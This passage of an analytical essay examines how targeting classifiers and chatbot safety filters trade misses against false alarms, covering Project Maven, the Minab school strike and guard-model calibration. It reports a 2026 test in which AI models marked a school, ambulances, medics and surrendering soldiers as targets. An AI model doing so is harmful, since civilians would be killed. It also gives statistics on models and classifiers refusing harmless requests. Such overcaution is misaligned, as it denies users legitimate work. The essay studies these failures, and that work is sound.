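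In *Army of None* (2018), former US Army Ranger Paul Scharre describes a girl of about five or six who walked a long loop around his sniper team on an Afghan mountainside while out with some goats. The team later realised she had been reporting their position to Taliban fighters by radio. Nobody on the team considered shooting her, but Scharre thinks the law made her a legitimate target. A classifier that followed the legal definition exactly would therefore have cleared her for attack, although one that went by looks would have labelled her a civilian. So even a perfect legal classifier would not block everything a decent soldier would refuse to do.

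Fighters without uniforms are even harder to identify. Suppose two men are digging beside a road at dusk, one to bury a bomb and the other to clear an irrigation ditch. If they look the same in the images, no classifier can tell them apart without other evidence, such as a week of earlier footage or an intercepted phone call.

A person's status can also change from hour to hour. Civilians lose their protection only "for such time" as they take a direct part in hostilities, so a farmer who fights at night and ploughs by day regains it each morning. The ICRC makes an exception for members of an armed group whose continuous function is to fight. The US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* goes further and denies this "revolving door" protection to anyone who participates regularly. Two armies could therefore label the same farmer differently, both correctly under their own readings of the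 law, and a classifier trained on one army's labels would make errors by the other's standard.

A wounded soldier still has the uniform and weapon of a lawful target. If he is lying face down beside a rifle, he may be unconscious or taking aim. A wounded soldier who keeps fighting remains a lawful target, but an attacker may not fire on someone they should have recognised as out of combat, even if they failed to notice. Medics may carry light weapons to defend themselves and their patients without losing protection, so a classifier that relies on rifles to identify combatants will misclassify some medics.

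These cases expose a gap in any governor that, like Arkin's, reads a class and a certainty for each target. A soldier with his hands up is still a member of the armed forces, so classifying him as a "combatant" with 99% certainty is accurate, but attacking him is unlawful. To block the attack, the governor needs a separate assertion that he is surrendering.

### What the doubt rule demands of a threshold

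Under Article 50 of Additional Protocol I, if there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must treat that person as one. Article 52 covers objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as schools, houses and places of worship, and requires an attacker in doubt to presume that the enemy is not using them for military action. Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets. In the terms used for veto layers, these rules make the law default-deny about targets.

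It is less clear how much doubt should stop an attack, and the treaty gives no number. When the United Kingdom ratified it, it declared that Article 50 applied only to "substantial doubt" remaining after an assessment of the available information, and did not override a commander's duty to protect troops. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, and its *Law of War Manual* long rejected the presumption. Under a 2023 revision, commanders are to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. In the trial of Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether a reasonable person with the attacker's information could have believed that the target was a combatant.

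An engineer still has to choose a number. Suppose that a weapon may fire only at people whom a classifier labels "combatant". The classifier wrongly gives that label to 5% of civilians, which is the miss rate, and fails to give it to 10% of combatants, which is the false-alarm rate. If $c$ is the share of civilians among the people the weapon examines, $m$ the miss rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, then the chance that a person with the label really is a combatant is

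$$\frac{(1-c)(1-f)}{(1-c)(1-f) + c\,m}.$$

With these invented error rates, the result depends heavily on the place:

| Where the weapon operates | Civilians among those examined | Chance that a labelled "combatant" is one |
|---|---|---|
| Trench line | 10% | 99.4% |
| Contested town | 50% | 94.7% |
| Village | 98% | 26.9% |

In the village, almost three out of four people labelled as combatants are civilians. Few readers of the law would say that leaves no doubt, although the classifier is no worse there than in the trenches. For the label to be right 95% of the time in the village, with the false-alarm rate unchanged, the miss rate would have to fall from the example's 5% to about 0.1%, or one civilian in 1,000.

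Arkin's threshold $\tau$ can implement the doubt rule only if $\lambda$, the certainty it is compared with, is an accurate probability in the place where the robot operates. Of the people the system classifies as combatants with 95% certainty, 95% should be combatants. A perceptual system that met this standard in trenches would be far too confident in a village unless someone adjusted it for the larger share of civilians. Arkin proposes setting $\tau$ separately for each mission, which could help, but someone would first have to estimate the share of civilians.

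Unlike the rule for weighing misses against false alarms, the doubt rule on its face doesn't allow a commander to accept more doubt about a person's status when the target would be valuable. The commander considers military value later, when weighing it against expected harm to nearby civilians. Like any default-deny rule, the doubt rule doesn't stop an attack when the commander is confident but wrong.

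### Sharkey, Sparrow and Arkin

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, argued in *The Evitability of Autonomous Robot Warfare* (2012) that machines could not meet these demands. Their sensors and vision systems were not good enough to distinguish combatants from civilians, particularly in fights with insurgents, or to recognise people who were wounded or surrendering. Better sensors would not be enough, he argued, because programmers had no definition of a civilian that they could translate into code, and machines lacked the common sense to interpret what they detected. His examples were children forced to carry empty rifles and insurgents burying their dead.

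In Arkin's simulated funeral, the governor held fire only because the soldiers were in a cemetery. If they had been burying a comrade in an open field, the cemetery rule would not have applied. Arkin could add a rule about burials, but the robot would then need a classifier that recognises them. Sharkey argues that the list of such circumstances is endless.

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, concentrates on surrender in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015). A white flag or raised hands count as surrender because of what the person means by them, and soldiers may have to surrender in situations where no standard signal is possible. Sparrow's objection that a weapon may fail to recognise surrender applies to weapons that search for targets over long periods. If only a short time passes between launch and impact, the target has little chance to surrender, and a human-fired shell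 or missile can't respond to surrender once it is in flight either. In *Robots and Respect* (2016), he accepts that the case for autonomous targeting is stronger in restricted settings than critics usually admit, though he still thinks there is something morally wrong with it.

Part of Sharkey's argument is out of date. Engineers no longer need to write down a definition of a civilian, because a vision model can learn from labelled examples, and current models can describe a scene in some detail. But if the people who label the training images can't tell a bomb-layer from a farmer, the model learns their guesses. The objection about context also still applies, because even a model trained on a great deal of material about funerals may not have enough evidence to identify a particular one.

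Arkin replies that autonomous weapons should be judged against human soldiers, who make mistakes and commit crimes. He argues that a machine that followed the laws of war better than they do would save civilian lives. He often cites a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, in which only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that they should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect. A robot does not act out of anger or revenge, and it can wait for better identification where a soldier might shoot first in self-defence. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Noncombatant* (2013), Arkin limits his proposal to narrow tasks, such as countering snipers or guarding a demilitarised zone.

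The survey supports only part of this. It concerns soldiers' attitudes to civilians, and a governor might well prevent abuse driven by contempt or rage. But it offers no evidence that a robot would be better than a soldier at recognising civilians. The governor could make the same mistake as a soldier who wants to obey the law but takes a shepherd for a fighter.

The argument about waiting is stronger, since new evidence can separate cases that look identical at first. But people who operate drones from a distance can already wait, so for many missions a robot should be compared with them, not with an infantryman under fire. On 29 August 2021, a US drone crew in Kabul followed a white Toyota for about eight hours before the strike that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Observers had mistaken the driver, an aid worker, for an Islamic State bomber, and an Air Force review later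 blamed confirmation bias and breakdowns in communication. More time gave them more footage, which they interpreted in line with their first classification. They were also under pressure not to wait, because the military expected an attack on its troops at the airport. The same urgency would have applied to a robot that didn't need to protect itself, if its job was to protect those troops.

### What would count as doing better than soldiers

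Arkin's comparison of soldiers and machines is partly a question of fact, and a fair test would give both the same scenes and background information. The scenes would need to include armed herders, fighters in ordinary clothes and wounded soldiers in realistic proportions. Testers would record misses and false alarms separately for each class, because good results on tanks could otherwise hide poor results on people trying to surrender.

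A machine could beat soldiers on misses by never firing, so researchers should compare their miss rates at the same false-alarm rate. To test the argument about waiting, they could give both increasingly long observation times and measure how quickly misses fall. If the machine's misses level off while it still confuses farmers with fighters, more observation time alone won't reduce them further.

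The test would have to be large. Showing with 95% confidence that a miss rate is below $p$ takes about $3/p$ independent cases with no misses. For the village's rate of roughly one in 1,000, that means about 3,100 civilians. Repeated frames of the same person would count as one case.

It is also hard to know how often soldiers misidentify people. *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (Khan, 2021), a New York Times investigation, compared the US military's assessments of civilian casualties in the air war against Islamic State with evidence from the places hit. The military attributed 4% of cases to misidentification. At the sites reporters visited, misidentification was a major factor in 17% of incidents, and those incidents accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries. The same machine might look worse than soldiers when compared with the first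 figure but better when compared with the second.

A lower error rate per attack would not necessarily mean fewer civilian deaths. If a system halves the rate of wrongful attacks but an army uses it to attack four times as often, the number of wrongful attacks doubles. Testing classifiers can show whether machines distinguish civilians from combatants better than soldiers do in given conditions, but not how armies would use the improvement. It also can't resolve Sparrow's objection that autonomous killing would be wrong even if machines made this distinction well.

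### Maven's 60%

Project Maven is the Pentagon's programme for finding objects in drone and satellite imagery with computer vision. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation by the monitoring group Airwars with The Intercept, reports that Google was the programme's first technology partner but left in 2018 after protests, and that the software company Palantir replaced it. People who doubt that machines can tell civilians from combatants often cite an accuracy of about 60% for Maven.

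Katrina Manson's *AI Warfare Is Already Here*, published by Bloomberg in February 2024, reported on the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which had been using Maven. Maven identified objects such as tanks correctly about 60% of the time, compared with about 84% for the corps's human analysts. In snow, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. At that time, Maven was therefore worse than people at a task much easier than recognising a civilian.

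If the number means that Maven recognised 60 of every 100 tanks, a veto layer that allowed fire only at recognised tanks would block attacks on the other 40. These false alarms endanger civilians only indirectly. The miss rate, the share of wrongful attacks that the layer fails to block, depends on how often the system mistakes a tractor or a school bus for a tank, which a recognition rate for tanks doesn't measure.

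The comparison is also more than two years old, and vision models have improved a great deal since. No comparable public figure seems to have replaced it. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) later reported on Maven's speed, finding that about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps could match the output of a targeting cell that had employed some 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This gives each person far more targets to check, and it doesn't show that the checks are as good.

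Even perfect object recognition would not settle whether someone is legally a civilian or a combatant, as a 2019 strike in Syria illustrates. US special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, near Barisha. Shabibi, drawing on a later book by Manson, writes that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The survivor, Barakat, said the three men inside were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. He lost an arm, and his two friends died. The US military rejected his claim and did not release the results of a second review.

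If Barakat's account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle moving near the raid, and a test of vehicle recognition would have scored this case as a success. The mistake was to treat the men in the vehicle as hostile, which nobody could have determined from the detection.

A human operator still stood between the detection and the attack. Dorsey (2026) argues in *Testing the Limits* that the limits AI companies set on fully autonomous weapons divert attention from tools like this one, which help people select and validate targets. According to *AI, international law, and the Minab test*, human control may be nominal if the operator lacks the time and judgment to evaluate a machine's recommendation. To work as a veto layer, the operator needs evidence about the people in the vehicle as well as a chance to reject the attack.

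### Somalia before and after Maven

Casualty records measure outcomes instead of labels, so they might seem to avoid these problems. According to Manson, Maven arrived in Somalia in December 2017, at the Baledogle airbase, where US special forces were stationed. Engineers first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. For Airwars, Shabibi compared civilian harm from US strikes before and after Maven's introduction. Harm increased afterward, and he found no evidence that the system had reduced it.

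That result counts against any confident claim that computer vision made the strikes safer, but it doesn't show that Maven caused the increase. In March 2017, about nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump declared parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities. This freed commanders from an Obama-era rule requiring near-certainty that no civilians would die. The US then carried out many more strikes. Looser rules could have raised both the number of attacks and the harm from each, even if target identification had improved.

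Dividing civilian deaths by strikes would adjust for the number of strikes but not for the looser rules, since commanders who need less certainty will also approve riskier attacks. It would be better to compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes that did not, under the same rules and in the same months. Outsiders can't make this comparison for Iraq and Syria because the number of strikes that Maven aided there remains classified, and they would need a similar record of Maven's use to make it for Somalia.

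### Fourteen models and a school in Minab

The most direct recent evidence on current AI models comes from *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons*, published on 17 November 2026 by Vals AI, an American company that evaluates models. Its researchers Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov tested 14 models from eight developers.

The researchers tested the models in three settings. For the first, they built a 3D scene of a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine, with soldiers, armoured vehicles, civilians, journalists, ambulances and medics. They asked the models to mark military targets in almost 200 views of the scene, which imitated those from attack, bomber and observer drones. According to the Albanian news site Albeu, an image model made the frames look realistic, and the researchers also used some real drone footage. In the second setting, models reported whether people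 were visible in a drone's images, and later received images of the same place after a strike. The third used real satellite images of Minab, a city in southern Iran where a school stands next to a military compound.

A US strike hit the school on 28 February 2026 and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The building was inside the perimeter of the neighbouring Revolutionary Guards naval base until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis that Livingstone (2026) reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*. The school is a good example of how a building's class depends on its use, which can change while the roof stays the same. *AI, international law, and the Minab test* argues that Iran also failed in its duty to keep civilians away from military targets. This failure made the school harder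 to distinguish from the base, but it did not cancel the children's protection.

Vals's images dated from 2024 and 2025, long after the wall went up. One showed a playground with children, so the models had some evidence of what the building was for. The researchers asked the models to identify military targets with coordinates or boxes, sometimes with a limit of three. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*, a response counted as marking the school if a box covered the building or a point fell inside its outline.

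Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 22 of 32 ordinary trials, or 69%. The count appears in NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*, a syndicated Bloomberg story. Albeu and NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* give the figures for several other models:

| Model | Drone responses that marked at least one target | Satellite trials that marked the school |
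|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 71% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | 36% | 41% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 79% | 34% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (DeepSeek) | 78% | 31% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | 17% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 6% | 0% |

The first column measures willingness to pick targets. Many of the scenes contained soldiers and armoured vehicles, so a response that marked something might have been correct. The second setting also tests willingness, because reporting that people are visible doesn't require judging who they are. GPT-6 Astra stopped cooperating in the seventh round and Claude Opus 5.5 in the eighteenth, while five models cooperated to the end.

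The second column reflects both how well a model distinguishes civilians from combatants and how often it marks targets at all. A model may leave the school unmarked because it recognises it as a school or because it marks nothing. In the ordinary drone trials, OpenAI's models mostly returned empty lists or refused, according to CNews' *ИИ-модели OpenAI, Anthropic и Google при тестировании наводили дроны на скорую* (2026). Their 0% on the school may therefore come from the same tendency not to mark targets.

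One can partly separate the two by writing

$$P(\text{marks the school}) = P(\text{marks anything}) \times P(\text{marks the school} \mid \text{marks anything}).$$

NDTV reports that Claude Opus 5.5 marked at least one target in 92% of its satellite responses. If roughly the same rate holds for the 32 trials, the model marked the school in about three-quarters of the responses in which it marked anything. Because few responses marked no target, the 69% rate for the school mostly reflects a failure to exclude it from the targets. An older model, Claude Opus 4.5, marked any target in only 6% of satellite responses, so it could not have marked the school more often than that even if it had chosen buildings at random.

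To spare the school, a model has to recognise it and then apply the rule that a school isn't a target, and the test does not separate these two steps. The same uncertainty affects the drone images, in which Claude Opus 5.5 drew boxes around ambulances, medical staff and about 14 civilians in a single scene, and several models marked soldiers who were surrendering. A model might have failed to detect the raised hands, or detected them and marked the soldier anyway. Researchers could separate the two steps by asking the model for a plain description of each person and building, then applying the legal rule in ordinary code. A veto layer with an upstream classifier would work the same way, so a model that recognised the school but misapplied the rule would do much better there.

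The samples are also small. The 95% confidence interval for 22 marks in 32 trials runs from about 51% to 82%, and the interval for zero marks in 32 extends up to about 11%. Because these trials all asked about one place, more trials in Minab would narrow the intervals but wouldn't show how often the models mark other schools, or schools that aren't beside a base. The rate for the school also doesn't show how many of the compound's real military buildings a model found, so the test can't be used to plot a model's misses against its false alarms.

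Vals AI says it did not set out to measure how accurately the models pick targets, whether their answers would satisfy the laws of war, or how they would perform in actual American military operations. It left out legal checks and human oversight, and it had no access to the versions of the models made for government use. An Anthropic spokesperson told Bloomberg that the test assessed Claude's image recognition, not its competence in any real military operation. The company also said that the examples broke its rules and that today's frontier systems are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons.

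The study doesn't settle the dispute between Arkin and his critics, because it had no human comparison and nobody designed these models as target classifiers. But it is evidence against the idea that a highly capable general model will respect the legal classes without special training and testing. Vals's requests never triggered a blocking classifier, so the models' own refusals were the only check.

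EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026) reports Vals's view that general-purpose models are still too slow and large for live targeting on a drone. The researchers worry more that someone could use a large model to label huge amounts of battlefield footage, then train a small, fast classifier on the labels. The classifier could repeat the large model's mistakes about medics and schools. If it labeled a school beside a base as a military building, a veto layer relying on that label would permit the attack.

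## Telling harmful from harmless requests to chatbots

The laws of war define who counts as a civilian, even if the definition is hard to apply, but a chatbot's developer first has to choose what the safety filter should judge. The filter could judge a request's topic, the harmfulness of the content, the likely consequence of answering or the user's intent. Each of these requires different evidence for a question such as "What dose of insulin is dangerous for an adult without diabetes?"

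| What the filter judges | Applied to the insulin question | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Is this about overdoses? | The request |
| Harmfulness of the content | Does the text ask for or contain something the policy forbids, such as instructions for poisoning? | The request or the answer, and a written policy |
| Likely consequence | Would an answer make it likelier that someone gets hurt? | What the reader could do with the answer, and what they could find out without it |
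| Intent | Does the sender want to hurt someone? | Facts about the sender |

A dangerous topic, a request for forbidden content, an intent to harm and an answer that would help cause harm often occur without one another. A student writing about a famous poisoning trial raises the topic without asking for anything forbidden. A novelist who wants a realistic murder may ask for forbidden content and mean no harm. Someone who plans to kill a relative may ask only what time the pharmacy closes, and the answer would make almost no difference.

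A filter that judges by topic is the easiest to build, but it blocks many harmless requests. Current chatbots are more selective. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) describes 265 cases in which a commercial model sometimes refused a request for something usable, such as instructions or code. Jordan rewrote each one as a request for an explanation of the same topic. In 263 cases, the model never clearly refused the rewritten request in four tries. The refusals therefore depended much more on what the user would get than on the topic.

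### A nurse and a poisoner

Suppose a nurse asks the insulin question because she has found a mistake on a patient's chart, and a man who plans to poison his wife sends exactly the same words. Any filter that reads only the request must treat them alike, so it will either refuse the nurse or help the man, and improving the filter can't remove this error.

If one in 100 people who send the question means harm, blocking it stops one person and refuses 99. Blocking therefore makes sense only if a miss is more than 99 times as bad as a false alarm. A poisoning is far worse than 99 unanswered questions, but a miss counts only for the harm that the answer adds. If the dose is in textbooks and only one would-be poisoner in 1,000 would fail without the chatbot, a miss adds, on average, a thousandth of a poisoning. A false alarm can also be serious if the nurse's patient is waiting. A designer therefore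 needs to estimate the consequences of answering, even if the filter is supposed to judge intent.

The wording of a request is only weak evidence of intent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two prompts that asked OpenAI's o3 model for the same technical details about igniting a material used in fireworks. The model answered the prompt that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one that began more bluntly. It would therefore give the details to a dangerous person who wrote like an engineer and refuse a hobbyist who wrote more bluntly.

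Evidence from outside a request can help more than its text in judging whether it is harmful. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application, as Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* reports. The applicants proposed to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. Such research can contribute to vaccines but can also produce a more dangerous virus. The application described the researchers as civilians, while Anthropic linked the work to a military research institute. According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, the company still couldn't determine whether their intentions were benign. It closed the accounts because the users had combined sensitive research with attempts to conceal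 it.

### From a written policy to a verdict

Developers usually build a guard model from a written policy. People or other models label example texts according to the policy, and training adjusts the guard until it reproduces most of the labels. The guard then scores each new text, and a threshold set by the developer determines the verdict.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes these steps for a classifier that protects Claude Fable 5, one of the company's most capable models. The policy is a collection of rules, which Anthropic calls a constitution, that separates allowed biology from biology the classifier should block. Staff rewrote the rules to exempt more harmless uses and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. They then built new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally blocked harmful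 and dual-use research. (Dual-use means that the same knowledge has both beneficial and harmful applications.)

If the guard is a language model that writes its verdict as a word, its score can be the probability it assigns to "unsafe" as that word. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes a guard trained to represent the strongest harmless reading and the strongest harmful reading of a prompt, then compare how well the prompt supports each before giving its verdict.

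This seems to suit the insulin question, which has exactly two such readings, but it doesn't account for how bad a miss would be. If 99 of 100 senders are harmless, a guard that picks the likelier reading will always allow the question. To weigh the harm of a miss against the harm of a wrongful refusal, a developer needs a score that is an accurate probability.

A score with this property is called calibrated. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024), Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models on 12 sets of texts and found that they tended to be overconfident. Newer guards may be better. But even a guard that is perfectly calibrated on its training data will overestimate the probability that a request is harmful if harmful requests are rarer in use. Similarly, a targeting system calibrated in trenches would overestimate the probability that a person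 in a village is a combatant.

Suppose that half the texts in the training data are harmful, and that the guard's scores are calibrated there. In use, a share $b$ of requests is harmful, but harmful and harmless requests otherwise look the same as before. If the guard gives a request the score $s$, the true probability $p$ that the request is harmful follows from

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{s}{1-s}\cdot\frac{b}{1-b}.$$

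If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a request that scores 0.9 has about a 0.9% chance of being harmful. A request would have to score 0.999 to have a 50% chance. A developer who read 0.9 as "90% likely to be harmful" and blocked requests with that score would block about 110 harmless requests for every harmful one.

### What counts as a correct label

Islam and colleagues trained three versions of their guard, each on a different public collection of labelled prompts, and tested every version on all three collections. They report F1, which combines the share of harmful prompts that a guard blocks with the share of blocked prompts that are harmful. A perfect guard scores 100.

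| Trained on | Tested on AEGIS 2.0 | Tested on WildGuardMix | Tested on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS 2.0 | 88.0 | 82.9 | 70.4 |
| WildGuardMix | 82.3 | 88.9 | 69.3 |
| ToxicChat | 79.4 | 73.8 | 83.7 |

On each test, the best version was the one trained on labels from the same source. Unfamiliar prompts may explain part of this, but the collections may also define "harmful" differently. If so, a guard that applies one collection's definition perfectly will still be marked wrong on some prompts from another. F1 doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and it doesn't determine the miss rate either. A guard with an F1 of 88 could miss 2% of harmful prompts and be right in 80% of its blocks, or miss 20% and be right in 98% of its blocks.

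Labellers also disagree about individual prompts. In Jordan's study, two OpenAI models labelled 2,490 prompts that chatbots had refused. The labels recorded whether a fully cooperative answer would provide something usable or only an explanation or opinion, and they matched for 92.0% of the prompts. For 399 borderline prompts, which a chatbot sometimes refused and sometimes answered, labels from two models made by different companies matched only 75.9% of the time.

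Disagreement between labellers limits how accurate a guard can appear. When two labellers give a prompt opposite labels, a guard can match only one of them. If they disagree on a share $d$ of the prompts, the guard's average agreement with the two can't exceed $1 - d/2$. For Jordan's borderline cases, this limit is about 88%, so a guard that disagreed with each labeller 12% of the time might have no fixable errors.

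Developers often take a majority vote among labellers and treat the result as the truth. A prompt that three of five labellers consider harmful then gets the same label as one that all five do. This makes the measured error rates look more definite than they are, especially near the policy's boundary, where the most difficult requests are. A guard can be clearly right or wrong under a particular written policy, but a request it wrongly allows under one company's policy may be acceptable under another's.

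The correct label for some requests is hardly in doubt. *CourtGuard* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants to "kill a process", which means to stop a running computer program. A guard that blocks this request has reacted to the word "kill", and no reasonable policy would justify the block.

### Harmless prompts with alarming words

The process example comes from XSTest, a 2023 test by Röttger and colleagues. It has 250 harmless prompts with alarming words or subjects and 200 similar-looking prompts that are unsafe. Without the unsafe prompts, a chatbot that answered everything would get a perfect score, because it would raise no false alarms.

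*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) reports both kinds of error for a research model that had just gone through safety training. The model refused 23 of the 250 safe prompts (9.2%) and failed to refuse 48 of the 200 unsafe ones (24.0%).

Commercial chatbots now do much better on harmless requests. In August 2026, Jordan gave six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google thousands of prompts from public test sets, each in a new conversation. The models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. They refused between 15.2% and 45.2% of those in FalseReject, a newer collection of prompts that look unsafe but are labelled safe.

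XSTest has been public for about three years, so developers have had plenty of time to fix the mistakes it exposes. The FalseReject results suggest that they have not solved the wider problem of chatbots refusing harmless requests. But other labellers might call some of the refused prompts harmful, so the true false-alarm rate on FalseReject could be lower than the refusal rate.

A filter's false-alarm rate also depends heavily on which harmless prompts it receives. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested a filter on ordinary science, mathematics and programming tasks, where the average refusal rate was 0.74%. On XSTest it was 15.56%, although the model refused 12.22% even without the filter. If 1% of harmless traffic resembled XSTest and the rest resembled the ordinary tasks, the overall refusal rate would be about 0.9%. But people who ask sensitive questions, as nurses and security engineers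 often do, would be refused nearly one time in six.

### Misses on plain requests

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives both error rates for several models on single messages. A miss here is a response that helped with the requested harm. The prompts cover 16 policy areas in seven languages. Anthropic tested each model alone and then with the system prompt (standing instructions) that it uses on Claude.ai.

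| Model | Misses, model alone | Misses, with Claude.ai instructions | False alarms, model alone | False alarms, with Claude.ai instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

The instructions reduced misses and increased false alarms for all four models, as a stricter threshold would. But misses fell by much more than false alarms rose, so the instructions probably also clarified the policy's boundaries for the models. A company that builds its own product on the bare model doesn't get this benefit unless it writes similar instructions.

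Some of the misses are open to dispute. Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 came from requests about illegal drugs. In one case, the model declined to name an injection dose but explained how to make injecting safer, a response that a nurse at a needle exchange might call good advice. Anthropic graded conservatively and flagged many such responses for their procedural detail, even when they discouraged drug use.

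An average can also hide a serious weakness in one area. According to *Section 8*, a summary of an earlier Anthropic system card, Claude Mythos Preview responded harmlessly to 97.84% of harmful requests overall but failed to do so for more than 25% of those about illegal drugs.

The same summary reports minimal differences between the seven languages. Anthropic's overall figures for Fable 5.1 pool the results from all seven. If each language had the same number of prompts, a miss rate of 20% in one and 2.9% in the other six would produce the same average of about 5.3%. All seven are major languages, so good results in them are weak evidence of how well the model does in smaller ones.

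Classifiers can make more errors on some dialects of a language than on others. Sap and colleagues, in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), found that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. The bias was already present in the human labels, and labellers were less likely to call a tweet offensive when they were told its dialect. Those classifiers predate today's guard models and were built to detect offensive language, not dangerous requests. But a guard trained on labels with the same bias could learn it too, and a test only in standard English would not reveal it.

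### Biology and cybersecurity requests

Anthropic measured the error rates in the table without the separate classifiers it runs in its products, and those classifiers can block many more requests than the model refuses. On OR-Bench-Hard, another collection of prompts that look unsafe but are labelled safe, Jordan found that the provider's classifier blocked 17.4% of the requests to Claude Opus 5, while the model refused 6.2%. The prompts differ from Anthropic's, so this result doesn't contradict the 0.09% in the table. But a model's low refusal rate doesn't show that users of the whole system will get few refusals.

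Anthropic accepted a very high false-alarm rate in biology when it released Fable 5 in June 2026. It blocked almost all biology queries because it thought the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Under the cost rule, a miss could be bad enough to justify blocking even if almost every sender was harmless. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* reports that the model's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions across all subjects, but someone who used the model only for biology would have been blocked far more often.

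A blocked request usually goes to a less capable model, which Anthropic calls a fallback. The user still gets an answer, so a false alarm is less of a problem for the user than a refusal would be, which justifies blocking requests at a lower probability of harm. But blocking a harmful request only partly prevents the harm, since the weaker model may still provide some help.

In August 2026, Anthropic updated the biology classifier and reported about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks, in which a request goes to a weaker model. Users can now get Fable 5's help with lab results, symptoms and schoolwork. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so professional biologists can't yet use Fable 5 for much of their research. The 85% figure is the reduction in fallbacks, not a false-alarm rate. Anthropic gives no matching figure for harmful requests the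 classifier missed, so readers can't tell how much of the reduction came from a better classifier and how much from a looser boundary.

Anthropic counts a blocked request as a false positive only if the classifier was not intended to block it. The classifier is intended to block dual-use questions, so when it blocks a virologist who asks them while working on a vaccine, Anthropic counts the block as correct. It would be a false positive if the classifier were meant to judge intent. Anthropic could therefore eliminate false positives by its own definition and still turn away thousands of harmless scientists.

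In cybersecurity, Anthropic uses the form of the software as a clue to the user's purpose. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in human-readable source code but not in compiled, machine-readable programs, because defenders usually have the source code and attackers often don't. The company acknowledges that some people have innocent reasons to examine compiled programs, but its classifier blocks their requests too.

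The cyber safeguards have two stages. The first monitors the model's internal activity and flags anything related to cybersecurity, and a separate language model then helps decide whether to block the conversation. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1's classifiers caught essentially all of the harmful examples. They blocked much less defensive coding than Fable 5's classifiers did, but more than those of Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin than for those two models because Fable 5.1 is better at cyberattacks, so each miss could do more harm. When Anthropic introduced an earlier cyber classifier, *Redeploying Fable 5* warned that it would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

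Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, a notice to users, explains that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations. A user can therefore trigger a block with text somebody else wrote. The notice also explains that Anthropic charges for some requests it blocks before the model answers, but only in the categories with the lowest false-positive rates, which include biology but not cybersecurity.

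Anthropic also lets organisations that do legitimate security or life-sciences work apply for access with fewer restrictions. This addresses the problem of the nurse and the poisoner by giving the system information about the sender that the text lacks. The information is still imperfect evidence of intent, because verifying a laboratory doesn't establish the purpose of every request its employees send. An honest student without a laboratory also can't benefit.

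### Judging the answer instead of the user

Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI argue that a model trained either to comply or to refuse has to infer the user's intent, and that this works especially badly for dual-use requests. They propose training the model to produce a safe answer whatever the intent. OpenAI used this method, called safe completions, for GPT-5 in 2025.

The training has two stages. In the first, the model learns to choose between a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. In the second, other models grade each response for safety, $s$, and helpfulness, $h$, both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

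$$r = h \cdot s.$$

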